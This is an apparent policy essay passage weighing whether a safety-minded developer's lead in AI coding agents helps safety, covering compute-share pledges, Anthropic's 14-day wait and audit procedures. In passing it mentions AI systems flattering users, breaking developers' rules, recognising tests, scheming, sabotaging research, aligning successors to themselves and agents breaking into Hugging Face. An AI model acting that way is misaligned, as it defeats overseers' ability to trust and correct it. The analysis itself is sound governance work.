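Speeding up AI R&D even slightly hurts plans that need calendar time, such as passing a law or raising money for a new alignment project. Supporters of advancing AI's conceptual reasoning answer that more capable AI research agents would do more safety work before AI became dangerous. That extra work would make up for lost time only in research, not in lawmaking or fundraising.

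Some critics also think that trustworthiness will be harder to achieve in AI than skill. People can hand off alignment research only to an AI that is good at it and honest about the results. Models may acquire the skill without special effort as they become more capable, but current ones can still flatter their users or break their developers' rules. These critics would rather work directly on trustworthiness, for instance by finding out how to test models that recognise when they are being tested.

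Supporters reply that today's models are aligned well enough for added skill to be useful. For example, they consider Claude Opus 5.5 much more helpful for experimental alignment work than Opus 4.1. This is a good reason to improve AI assistants whose work people check, but a weaker one for a handoff, where people would no longer check most of the work.

Greenblatt and Stastny's view suggests that the answer depends on the developer. They expect that if companies continue as they are, AIs that are not aligned, wise or competent enough will pose somewhat more risk than AIs that scheme. But for a developer that tries hard to reduce risk and has months to spare, they think scheming probably accounts for most of the remaining danger. That developer resembles the careful leader that defenders of a coding lead imagine, so such a leader might gain less from a wiser AI than from better ways to tell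 whether its AI is scheming.

### The redundancy defence

Supporters of outside work on conceptual reasoning also argue that it would speed up AI R&D only negligibly, because companies already work so hard on making AI better at AI R&D. Suppose that companies together put 1,000 units of effort a year into that goal and only 5 into conceptual reasoning. If an outside group adds another 5 units to conceptual reasoning, and a tenth of that work also helps with AI R&D, the group doubles the effort on conceptual reasoning while adding 0.05 per cent to the effort on AI R&D.

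Outsiders may be able to improve conceptual reasoning easily without being able to speed up AI R&D as well. Some critics see a contradiction here because the two skills overlap, but a neglected skill can have easy improvements left when a heavily funded, partly overlapping one does not.

More generally, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* lists as a "dangerous argument" the claim that advancing capabilities matters little if others would soon do the same work. Its example is Paul Christiano's defence of research on training models from human feedback. Christiano argued that others were increasingly certain to develop the method anyway, and that safety research generally contributes only a small part of total capabilities progress. The reply is that markets become efficient only under heavy competition, when people with the relevant knowledge make the effort.

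By that standard, the defence is fairly strong for AI R&D today, since several rich companies are competing to automate it. It is much weaker for skills that companies neglect, because an outside group could make a large difference there. Better conceptual reasoning might help with one such skill, finding flaws in the measures that keep a misaligned AI under control. The redundancy defence therefore does not answer williawa's objection about scheming.

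This argument is also of little use to a company that leads in coding agents. The outside group can argue that its contribution is negligible next to the companies' enormous efforts, but the leading company supplies part of those efforts itself. If it supplied 300 of the 1,000 units in the example, its withdrawal would cut the effort on AI R&D by 30 per cent, at least until others replaced it.

The leader could still argue that if it held back, rivals would soon build equally good agents. But safety researchers would then have those agents anyway, so the leader's own contribution to safety would also be small.

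A company that leads in AI coding might answer that its agents can help build the missing reasoning tools. *AI for AI for epistemics* argues that automated R&D could bring strong tools for improving people's knowledge and judgement much sooner. But developers may still need human judgement to label examples and design the tools, and this judgement becomes relatively more expensive as agents take over the rest of the work. So the company would have to set aside some of its experts' time as well as its agents' time. Even then, AI R&D skill would arrive before the tools for judging how to use it, which is the reverse of the order Forethought recommends.

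## What leading adds to having access

Safety researchers at a university, a government institute or a rival laboratory can buy access to the best coding agent once it goes on sale. So premise 3, that a careful developer's lead makes AI labour available for safety work earlier or puts it to better use, depends on advantages that a customer can't buy. Such an advantage justifies a lead only if a company in second or third place wouldn't have it too.

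### What a customer can't buy

Developers use new models before they sell them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But a developer in second place also has unreleased models, so its safety team is behind the leader's only by the gap between the two companies' internal models.

Being slightly behind may slow research only a little. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of companies waiting 60 days before using each new model for AI R&D. They estimated that superintelligence would arrive only about four months later, because researchers would keep using a deployed model that is "only slightly behind". The delay exceeds 60 days, presumably because each wait also delays work on later models. Safety research mostly doesn't contribute to building the next model, so early use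 may help safety researchers less than capabilities researchers.

A customer also normally gets only a model's answers. Interpretability researchers need its weights, and people who study how training goes wrong need unfinished models, like the early Opus 4.8 that Anthropic's agents improved. Every developer, whatever its rank, has this access to its own models, and anyone can download an open-weight model such as GLM 5.2. A lead helps here only if a failure first appears in the most capable model. Even then, the leader can share its access. Under the plan Amodei proposed in September, outside evaluators with employee-like access would help assess training pipelines as well as finished models.

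A company's internal computing power depends more on its money than on its rank, so a rich company can run more agents than the leader, even if each is slightly worse. The published safety experiments were also cheap enough for a well-funded non-profit. The weak-to-strong experiment cost about $18,000, and each of Chen and colleagues' week-long experiments would cost $48,000 plus the cost of the agents, assuming $3 per processor-hour. A non-profit couldn't afford to retrain a frontier model repeatedly, but a developer in second place could.

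Withholding a model requires a lead, because it achieves little if a rival already sells something comparable. The head start that defenders got in Project Glasswing depended on such a lead. A leader can also slow down without falling behind while its lead lasts. But leaders seem reluctant to slow down alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly believe they can't safely slow the race by themselves. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's October share-sale filing as saying that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, it would slow down only if the whole industry did.

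In November, Anthropic nevertheless delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which he considers a slight underestimate. Other research continued during the six weeks, so stopping everything would have had a larger effect.

### The Race to the Top

For Amodei, the main advantage of leading is influence over other developers, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In his November essay, he says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and giving rivals reasons to adopt them, and he stresses that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other companies can copy published safety methods, and the public can use published risk analyses to oversee the industry.

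Recruitment is another way to influence other companies. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Amodei writes that a leading company can "pull others upward with more force" but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. He admits to many mistakes in handling this tension, but says that "our track record validates the overall strategy" and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

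There is some evidence of influence. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a great idea and wrote "we will do the same" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). President Trump then attacked the wider proposal to slow down, and Grech noted that Altman had not defended it as of 17 September. Still, the White House accord with AI companies later that month recommended measures similar to embedded evaluation.

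It is less clear that Anthropic had to be ahead to get that answer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman saying in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", and reports that OpenAI researchers had signed a petition asking for the same. A respected company in second place might have persuaded him just as easily.

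Critics also dispute the track record. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an October exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies' conduct. Calvin's complaints included $500 billion in computing deals, heavy internal spending on faster AI R&D, and an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that the deals and spending were ordinary business, but conceded that the company could have handled the comment better. He also listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, including strict safeguards against biological weapons, the delay of Mythos, and support for a state AI safety law when regulation was unpopular.

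Those choices are good evidence that Anthropic will make some sacrifices for safety. But validating the strategy also requires knowing how much faster the field moved because Anthropic was ahead, and a list of sacrifices can't show that. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a response to the November essay, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practice. He thinks the better practice doesn't justify the race because even Anthropic's best practice is, in his view, badly inadequate. He also points out that a company can pursue the Race to the Top from second place. Amodei largely grants that last point in his footnote. They still disagree about how much extra influence first place brings, which nobody has measured.

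### How a lead speeds up rivals

Sales are one of several ways the acceleration that Amodei concedes can happen, because any company that buys a coding agent can use it for AI research. Anthropic limits this by refusing to sell to companies based in China, one of the costly choices on Amodei's list. No developer appears to have published how much of its research relies on a competitor's agents. OpenAI and Google have strong agents of their own, so they would gain only the difference between those and the leader's, while a small developer might gain a great deal. A larger lead makes the product more useful to both outside safety researchers and competitors, and the leader can't withhold it from everyone outside the company without also losing the benefit to outside safety research.

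Rivals also learn from a leader's success what is worth building. Claude Code was earning about $2.5 billion a year in February 2026 and more than $14 billion a year by June, pulling far ahead of its competitors, according to *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). In July its growth slowed, while growth in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, sped up, and Codex reached 20 million weekly users in August. An outside tracker put growth over the four weeks to 10 August at 20.8 per cent for Codex and 5.2 per cent for Claude Code. At those rates Codex would double in about 15 weeks, and Claude Code in just over a year.

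Rivals also seem to have narrowed the gap in quality. In his reading of the filing, Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's models did poorly in practical quality relative to its rivals' during the third quarter, when users disliked several Opus releases and OpenAI's Astra impressed people.

But OpenAI had not clearly caught up for good. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reported in November that two companies had 70 per cent of business spending on AI coding, and that one was far ahead and pulling further away. Sales and user numbers are weak evidence of capability because price and habit affect them, and because OpenAI had built Codex into ChatGPT, which already had a huge audience. Epoch AI's November tests, in which Claude Fable 5.2 outscored GPT-6.2 Astra, are more relevant to research and also favour Anthropic. The evidence from 2026 suggests that a lead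 can shrink within months and grow again with the next model.

The leader's revenue helps it buy computing power, some of which can go to safety research. Anthropic's annualized revenue was nearly $4.5 billion in July 2025, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, and about $65 billion in July 2026, according to Huxiu's article. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that revenue now exceeds the company's computing costs and that the company has made commitments of about $800 billion. That is about twelve years of revenue at the July 2026 rate, so Anthropic needs rapid growth or much more investment to pay for its commitments, and either depends on keeping its agents competitive.

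Mowshowitz also takes the filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning that race and objects to leaving the industry to regulate itself.

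A strong leader also gives competitors a reason to release sooner. Even a company with no interest in catastrophic risk may want to hold back a model to fix bugs and security holes, but it loses more customers by waiting when they can switch to something better. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September because he did not want to contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI to build systems that may be impossible to control. Axios reported that he said neither company was acting responsibly.

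### Critics on how much sooner AI arrives

Critics who think Anthropic brings dangerous AI closer disagree about how much. The harshest start with the work several of its founders did at OpenAI, before Anthropic existed, on GPT-2, GPT-3 and the *scaling laws*, which describe how models improve with more data, computing power and size. They argue that this work and the later competition from Anthropic removed most of the obstacles to products like ChatGPT, which might otherwise have arrived years later.

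Other critics agree that the early work mattered but think Anthropic's research on automating AI R&D now shortens the time until advanced AI only a little. Several companies would be racing without Anthropic, and it seems to have revealed little about how to build reasoning models until its rivals had done so. For comparison, one critic guessed that ChatGPT's release brought advanced AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks. These critics worry more that competition from Anthropic makes OpenAI less careful, and that open talk of recursive self-improvement draws more companies and governments into a hostile race.

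Defenders reply that without Anthropic, the frontier would have been left to OpenAI and Google. They doubt that government evaluators would then have had as much access to models, or that anyone would have launched something like Glasswing. This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's existence, but it is weaker support for a lead in coding, because Anthropic could do most of these things from second place.

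### If the second-placed developer had led

The value of the lead depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the second-place developer would have reached a dangerous level of AI in month 24 and continued without pausing. With a careful company in the lead, imitation and competition bring that date forward to month 22. This is a speed-up by a factor of 1.09, close to the 1.1 in the earlier illustration. The careful company has a three-month lead, so it reaches the same level in month 19, then pauses until its rival catches up.

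With the lead, dangerous AI arrives after 22 months instead of 24, but a careful developer has three of those months to use agents just below the dangerous level for safety work. If each of the three is worth three ordinary months of safety work, the total is 19 + 3 × 3, or 28 months' worth, compared with 24 without the lead.

| Assumption | Safety work if the careful company leads | Safety work if the other developer leads |
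|---|---|---|
| Three-month gap, all of it spent on safety | 28 | 24 |
| One-month gap, all of it spent on safety | 24 | 24 |
| Six-month gap, all of it spent on safety | 34 | 24 |
| Three-month gap, but the lead doesn't speed up the field | 30 | 24 |
| Three-month gap, but the careful company doesn't stop | 19 | 24 |
| Three-month gap, but the other developer would also have stopped, for two months | 28 | 30 |

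The calculation leaves out the help that safety researchers get from slightly better agents along the way. Including it would favour the careful company a little. The calculation also assumes that the company knows how far behind its rivals are, although it can't see their unreleased models.

The lead is worth having only if the careful company stops. If it doesn't, the lead takes away five months of safety work, and a larger lead would take away more. Anthropic's conduct gives mixed evidence on whether it would stop. It delayed a training run and promised to wait 14 days before using new frontier models for capabilities research, but its filing indicates that it won't slow down much unless others do. A short gap would also leave it little time to use, and the events of 2026 suggest that the gap can close quickly.

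The other developer's practices matter nearly as much. OpenAI's security failures in July were more serious than Anthropic's, which supports preferring that Anthropic lead. But OpenAI delayed training after the attack, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously. If OpenAI would have stopped for even two months, the three-month lead in the example does more harm than good.

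Amodei also argues that if careful companies don't build AI, authoritarian states will. That would be much worse, but if Anthropic lost its lead in coding agents, the next leader would probably be OpenAI, another American company. The argument supports an American lead over China, whichever American company holds it.

### What would show that someone else would have done it

When rivals quickly match a leader's product, they may have been about to build it anyway, or the leader may have shown them it was worth building. To tell which, we need to know when they decided to build it. If a rival had funded the work before the leader succeeded, or had found the main methods independently, that would support the claim that someone else would have built the product without the leader. If the rival had the means but declined to invest until the leader was making money, or brought its release forward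 in response to the leader, that would count against the claim.

The history of language models is a counterexample. Google invented the Transformer, and after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, Google's head of AI research urged the company to pool its computing power for one giant model. Executives did not agree until ChatGPT's success alarmed them more than two years later.

Coding agents look different, because someone else almost certainly would have built them. OpenAI released a programming model called Codex in 2021, and it released a coding agent of the same name about two months after the preview of Claude Code in 2025. It can hardly have started from nothing in two months. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have pushed coding agents as hard in the summer of 2026 without seeing Claude Code's revenue, and dated budgets or staffing plans could help to answer that. Anthropic redacted parts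 of METR's assessment to avoid accelerating other developers, which makes sense only if they don't yet know what it knows. This suggests that rivals would not have done everything as early as Anthropic did.

Anthropic's six-week delay is a small test of its influence on rivals. If OpenAI and Google keep to their plans, that would suggest Anthropic's pace has little effect on theirs. It would also be disappointing for the Race to the Top, which depends on rivals responding to the leader. A defender who claims both that rivals would have built the same agents just as soon and that they follow Anthropic on safety therefore has to explain why they copy its precautions more readily than its products.

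## Reserving AI labour for safety

A developer that owns a coding agent decides which staff may use it, for what work, and from when. It can therefore set rules that favour safety work, even if the agent helps capabilities research more. It can commit a fixed share of its computing power or AI labour to safety work, give safety researchers early access to each new model, or make capabilities researchers wait for it.

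### A fixed share of computing power

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the team that Leike led with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist at the time. Ten months later both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had at times been "struggling for compute". Fortune magazine, citing several people familiar with the team's work, reported that the team had never received close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

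Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, safety would have received much less than a fifth of its later computing power, because the pledge covered only what the company had secured by mid-2023. If a company's computing power tripled every year, for example, a fifth of the starting amount would be less than 1 per cent of the total after three years. OpenAI also doesn't appear to have published a schedule or a running total, so outsiders couldn't notice the shortfall until people left and talked about it.

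No laboratory appears to publish a regular, independently checked figure for what it spends on safety. Anthropic took a step towards one in September, when it released measurements that include a snapshot of how it allocates its computing power. It also plans to have outside evaluators monitor such numbers from inside the company.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that dozens of Anthropic's technical employees have left capabilities teams in recent months to work on alignment, security or safeguards. Over 100 of their colleagues, including some senior leaders of capabilities research, are now making the same move. Moving people may well help safety more than moving chips, because so much alignment research is held up by the need for human judgement. It also takes experienced people away from capabilities research. But nobody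 can work out what share of staff has moved without knowing how many people work on each side.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a legal minimum for the computing power that companies devote to safety research. They would have to spend perhaps 5 per cent of their computing power on it at first, and perhaps 25 per cent later, or donate that share to safety non-profits. Regulators would find it very hard to tell safety research from capabilities research, so the proposal would also make companies publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this share for capabilities research would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

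Requiring publication could make the research less useful, because researchers might avoid testing ideas on the company's real training code if they had to reveal it. The AI Futures Project would let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask outside auditors for further exceptions. It would start by reserving 5 per cent for safety, because the loss would be tolerable even if companies in effect used all of it for capabilities.

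Computing power for safety has to come from another use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. If the laboratory takes chips from capabilities research, safety researchers get more time before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models. If it takes them from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same schedule.

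In Gan's standard case, a programme that diverts chips from serving customers to safety work, most heavily at the start, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. If the initial risk is 25 per cent, the programme cuts it to 14 per cent. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on extra computing power producing more safety knowledge. If half of safety work has to wait for people, as in the earlier illustration, doubling the number of agents hardly speeds it up.

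### How an outsider could check a share

To verify a share, an auditor has to know what all of a company's chips are doing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose this procedure:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, which model it used and how many chip-hours it took.
2. AI classifiers and people sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else.
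3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities work.
4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

In their sample report, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research and 4 per cent for other research. The numbers illustrate the format and don't describe a real company.

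A company could cheat by running jobs on chips that aren't in the log, using computing power outside the company, or labelling capabilities work as safety. Dean and Larsen think a company that wanted to evade a slowdown could get around their basic procedure, but that further measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent. If they mean 6 per cent of all the company's computing power, the procedure could confirm a large cut in capabilities research, such as one from 64 to 19 per cent, but not a 5 per cent safety share, because the error could be larger than the share itself. For a small share, requiring the company to publish the research is probably a better check.

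### Giving safety researchers new models first

Companies could also give each new model to safety researchers before capabilities researchers get it. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies do AI R&D only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier, ideally with exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety research. Safety teams could then use each model up to nine months before capabilities teams. If the exemptions proved too complicated or too easy to abuse, the project would drop them, or limit the safety exemption to research done with the share of computing power whose results the company must publish.

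Other arrangements give early access to outsiders. In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply to test its o3 model before its public release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic now has evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models. These arrangements help people find a model's faults before release. But like Project Glasswing, they don't give safety work a head start over capabilities research, because the company's own capabilities researchers can use the model during the same weeks.

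The recent experiments suggest roughly how long a head start needs to be. The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment worked for five days, and those that improved an early Opus 4.8 took about 60 hours. A safety team that had its benchmarks and software ready could finish such an experiment within two weeks of getting a new model. A team that first had to decide what to measure probably couldn't, and agents help less with that decision than with any other part of alignment research.

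Early access is also risky because safety researchers who immediately use the newest model for alignment work give some of the most sensitive research to the least tested model. The AI Futures Project would keep new models out of AI R&D partly to postpone the time when an AI could sabotage the research and align its successor to itself. Studying a new model in its first weeks is safer than relying on it as a researcher.

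A company could keep its promise in name only by giving safety researchers an unfinished version of the model or very few chips to run it on. It could also let capabilities researchers use the safety team's findings, or assign some capabilities researchers to the safety team for a few weeks. Safety researchers can tell an auditor when they received a model and what they could do with it. But only the company's records show when capabilities researchers started using it, so an auditor needs the same logs as for checking a share of computing power reserved for safety.

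### Anthropic's fourteen-day experiment

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to improve the capabilities of future models. The rule doesn't cover safety research, so it also gives Anthropic's safety researchers a two-week head start. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei regards the delay as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

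Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. The wait would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones. He sees it as a way to draw a line between two extremes. Companies have used AI for years to write code that filters data, which is harmless enough, but he thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let a model build its successor without any human intervention or understanding.

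Anthropic's own wait is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from competition and investors, and reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time. Amodei replies that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

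The wording leaves several ways around the rule. Developers train models in stages, so capabilities researchers could use an unfinished version before the 14 days begin. A company could also release many small improvements, none of which clearly advances the frontier. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) adds that a company could run the restricted model on hidden chips or use another company's public model for its research. It could even have outsiders do AI R&D with the released model and then use their results.

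An auditor could search the logs for any use of the new model during the wait and see which research jobs it started. As with a fixed share, this works only if the logs cover all the company's chips. Without an auditor who has access to those logs, the public has to rely on the company's own account.

### How much time a wait would buy

The AI Futures Project has put waiting periods into its forecasting model. Lifland reports these median delays:

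| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI R&D | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, AI R&D counts as fully automated once an AI matches the best people at AI research. The estimates for 60 to 90 days assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland calls this generous, and Amodei's proposal would cover only large improvements. The estimates for 14 days assume the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

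Each figure is the median of a wide range of simulated outcomes, and Lifland says the uncertainty is high. Where the median is two weeks, the actual delay could be much shorter or longer. It depends heavily on how quickly AI takes over AI R&D, and the project's own staff disagree about that. Their median dates for the full automation of software engineering, an earlier milestone, run from 2027 to 2030.

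Making capabilities researchers wait for new models sets them back more as progress speeds up. When models improve slowly, a two-week-old model is nearly as good as the newest one. If a new generation arrived every 45 days, two weeks would be almost a third of a generation. This makes a wait easier to agree on than most restrictions, because people who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly should expect it to have little effect on capabilities work.

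Neither the 14-day rule nor the 60-to-90-day rule would be enough to put safety ahead. In an example from the AI Futures Project, AI takes 18 months to get from fully automated coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. If the whole delay fell within that time, the 14-day rule would lengthen it by about 5 per cent and the 60-to-90-day rule by 19 to 28 per cent. If safety research continued at full speed, the invented speed-up ratio of 0.51 would rise to 0.54 under the shorter wait and to between 0.61 and 0.65 under the longer ones.

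### Objections to the wait

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait almost worthless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control. If all progress halted during each wait, the rule would delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He thinks six may be far too high an estimate, in which case the delay would be even shorter.

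The assumption that progress halts also favours Anthropic, because its researchers can keep working with the previous model. The AI Futures Project's median is four weeks, a third of Häggström's figure, but it refers to a different milestone.

Häggström's deeper objection is that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait until competitors have to do the same. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that. Amodei rejects the premise because he believes companies can build AI safely if they make the right choices. But he also says the industry needs to slow down at this stage, and two weeks is a small step for someone who believes that.

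Lifland welcomes waiting periods but would make them longer than 90 days. His colleagues' main proposal is a *research compute cap*, a limit on the share of its computing power that a company may spend on capabilities research. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think even a year's delay would most likely not prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

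The difference between a year and five months depends on how strict each rule is. A 15 per cent cap would be drastic for a company that uses most of its chips for research, and a nine-month wait would do more than a three-month one. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good as waits or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a wait has more lasting benefits.

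Evidence about why Anthropic has sped up may favour the cap. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. After allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's own share below half. If that is right, a rule that restricts only which model researchers use would leave much of the acceleration in place. But Tadepalli's argument relies partly on Anthropic's incentives, while METR's staff examined internal data.

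Amodei is open to limits on computing power but prefers to block the training or deployment of new models until their safeguards are good enough. According to Johnson, Amodei's reason is that such pauses give companies an incentive to build safer technology. Lifland objects that if a rule delays only training, researchers will keep finding better methods. The next permitted training run can then use all of them at once, causing a sudden burst of progress. A short wait could have a similar but smaller effect if researchers spend the 14 days preparing work for the new model.

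A longer legal wait might also shrink the United States' lead over China. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at about four to eight months in raw capability, so a delay of 3.5 to 5 months could use up most of it. The project expects the actual loss to be smaller, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. If American companies stopped entirely, it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up.

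### The case for a first trial

The best argument for the 14-day experiment is that it gives Anthropic practice at sorting its research into permitted and forbidden uses, which would be hard to do for the first time in an emergency. Lifland values the experiment partly as practice. He also expects that, if Anthropic keeps it up, the wait will matter more than the six-week training delay.

The trial would be much more useful to others if Anthropic published what happened. It could report when it finished training each model and when it first used that model for capabilities research, which exemptions staff requested, and how often reviewers disagreed about a project. It could also say whether capabilities researchers switched to a rival's model, and what safety researchers accomplished in their two weeks. An embedded evaluator could confirm most of this without revealing how the models work.

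A two-week wait is a fairly small concession in a race where, by Amodei's account, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Because the concession is small, the trial is easy to start and easy for rivals to copy, but it also provides little evidence that Anthropic would accept a wait that lost it the lead.

### Whether better oversight of long tasks is safety work

All these rules require someone to decide which projects count as capabilities research, or to find a way of avoiding the decision. Suppose a team is looking for a way to supervise an agent that works alone for a week. A method that shows people where the agent went wrong would help them catch cheating and sabotage, but a developer could also use it in training to make the next agent better at week-long work. The same project would fare differently under each proposal:

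| Rule | Treatment of the project | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Depends on what the research aims to improve | The team can use the new model if its stated aim is safety |
| Larsen and Dean's cap | Capabilities work, because it has some benefit for capabilities | The team competes with model training for the same limited chips |
| AI Futures Project's safety share | Permitted if the company publishes the work | Rivals get the method as well |

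Larsen and Dean use a broad definition because a narrow one would be easy to exploit. But a company under commercial pressure might respond to their cap by cutting oversight research before training. Anthropic's rule protects oversight research but relies on the researchers' account of their aims, which is hard for outsiders to test.

The simplest definition of capabilities work would include everything an AI company does, but Westover and Sheffield point out that this would leave no computing power for safety. They regard work that uses little computing power as too minor to worry about. That would exempt small oversight experiments, but not necessarily those in which hundreds of agents work for a week at a time.

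Safety work could also advance capabilities substantially. The AI Futures Project's plan has a 25 per cent safety share and leaves only 5 per cent of computing power for capabilities research. Its model assumes that the safety work advances capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of computing power used on them directly, which would double the effective total. Nobody has measured the true figure. It also matters for promises to reserve a fixed share for safety, because Gan finds that committing to one early has little downside unless safety work also advances capabilities.

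It may be easier to check how a company uses the results of oversight research than why it did the research. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log whether a model's output feeds into training. An oversight method could count as safety work while people use it only to test or monitor agents, and as capabilities work once it helps to score training runs. This rule would encourage developers to keep some methods for validation alone, as Leike recommends. But it would misclassify much alignment work as capabilities work, including the fixes that Chen and colleagues' agents found, because those fixes work by training the model. Such work would need an exemption, and auditors would have to make sure that companies didn't use it for ordinary capabilities training.
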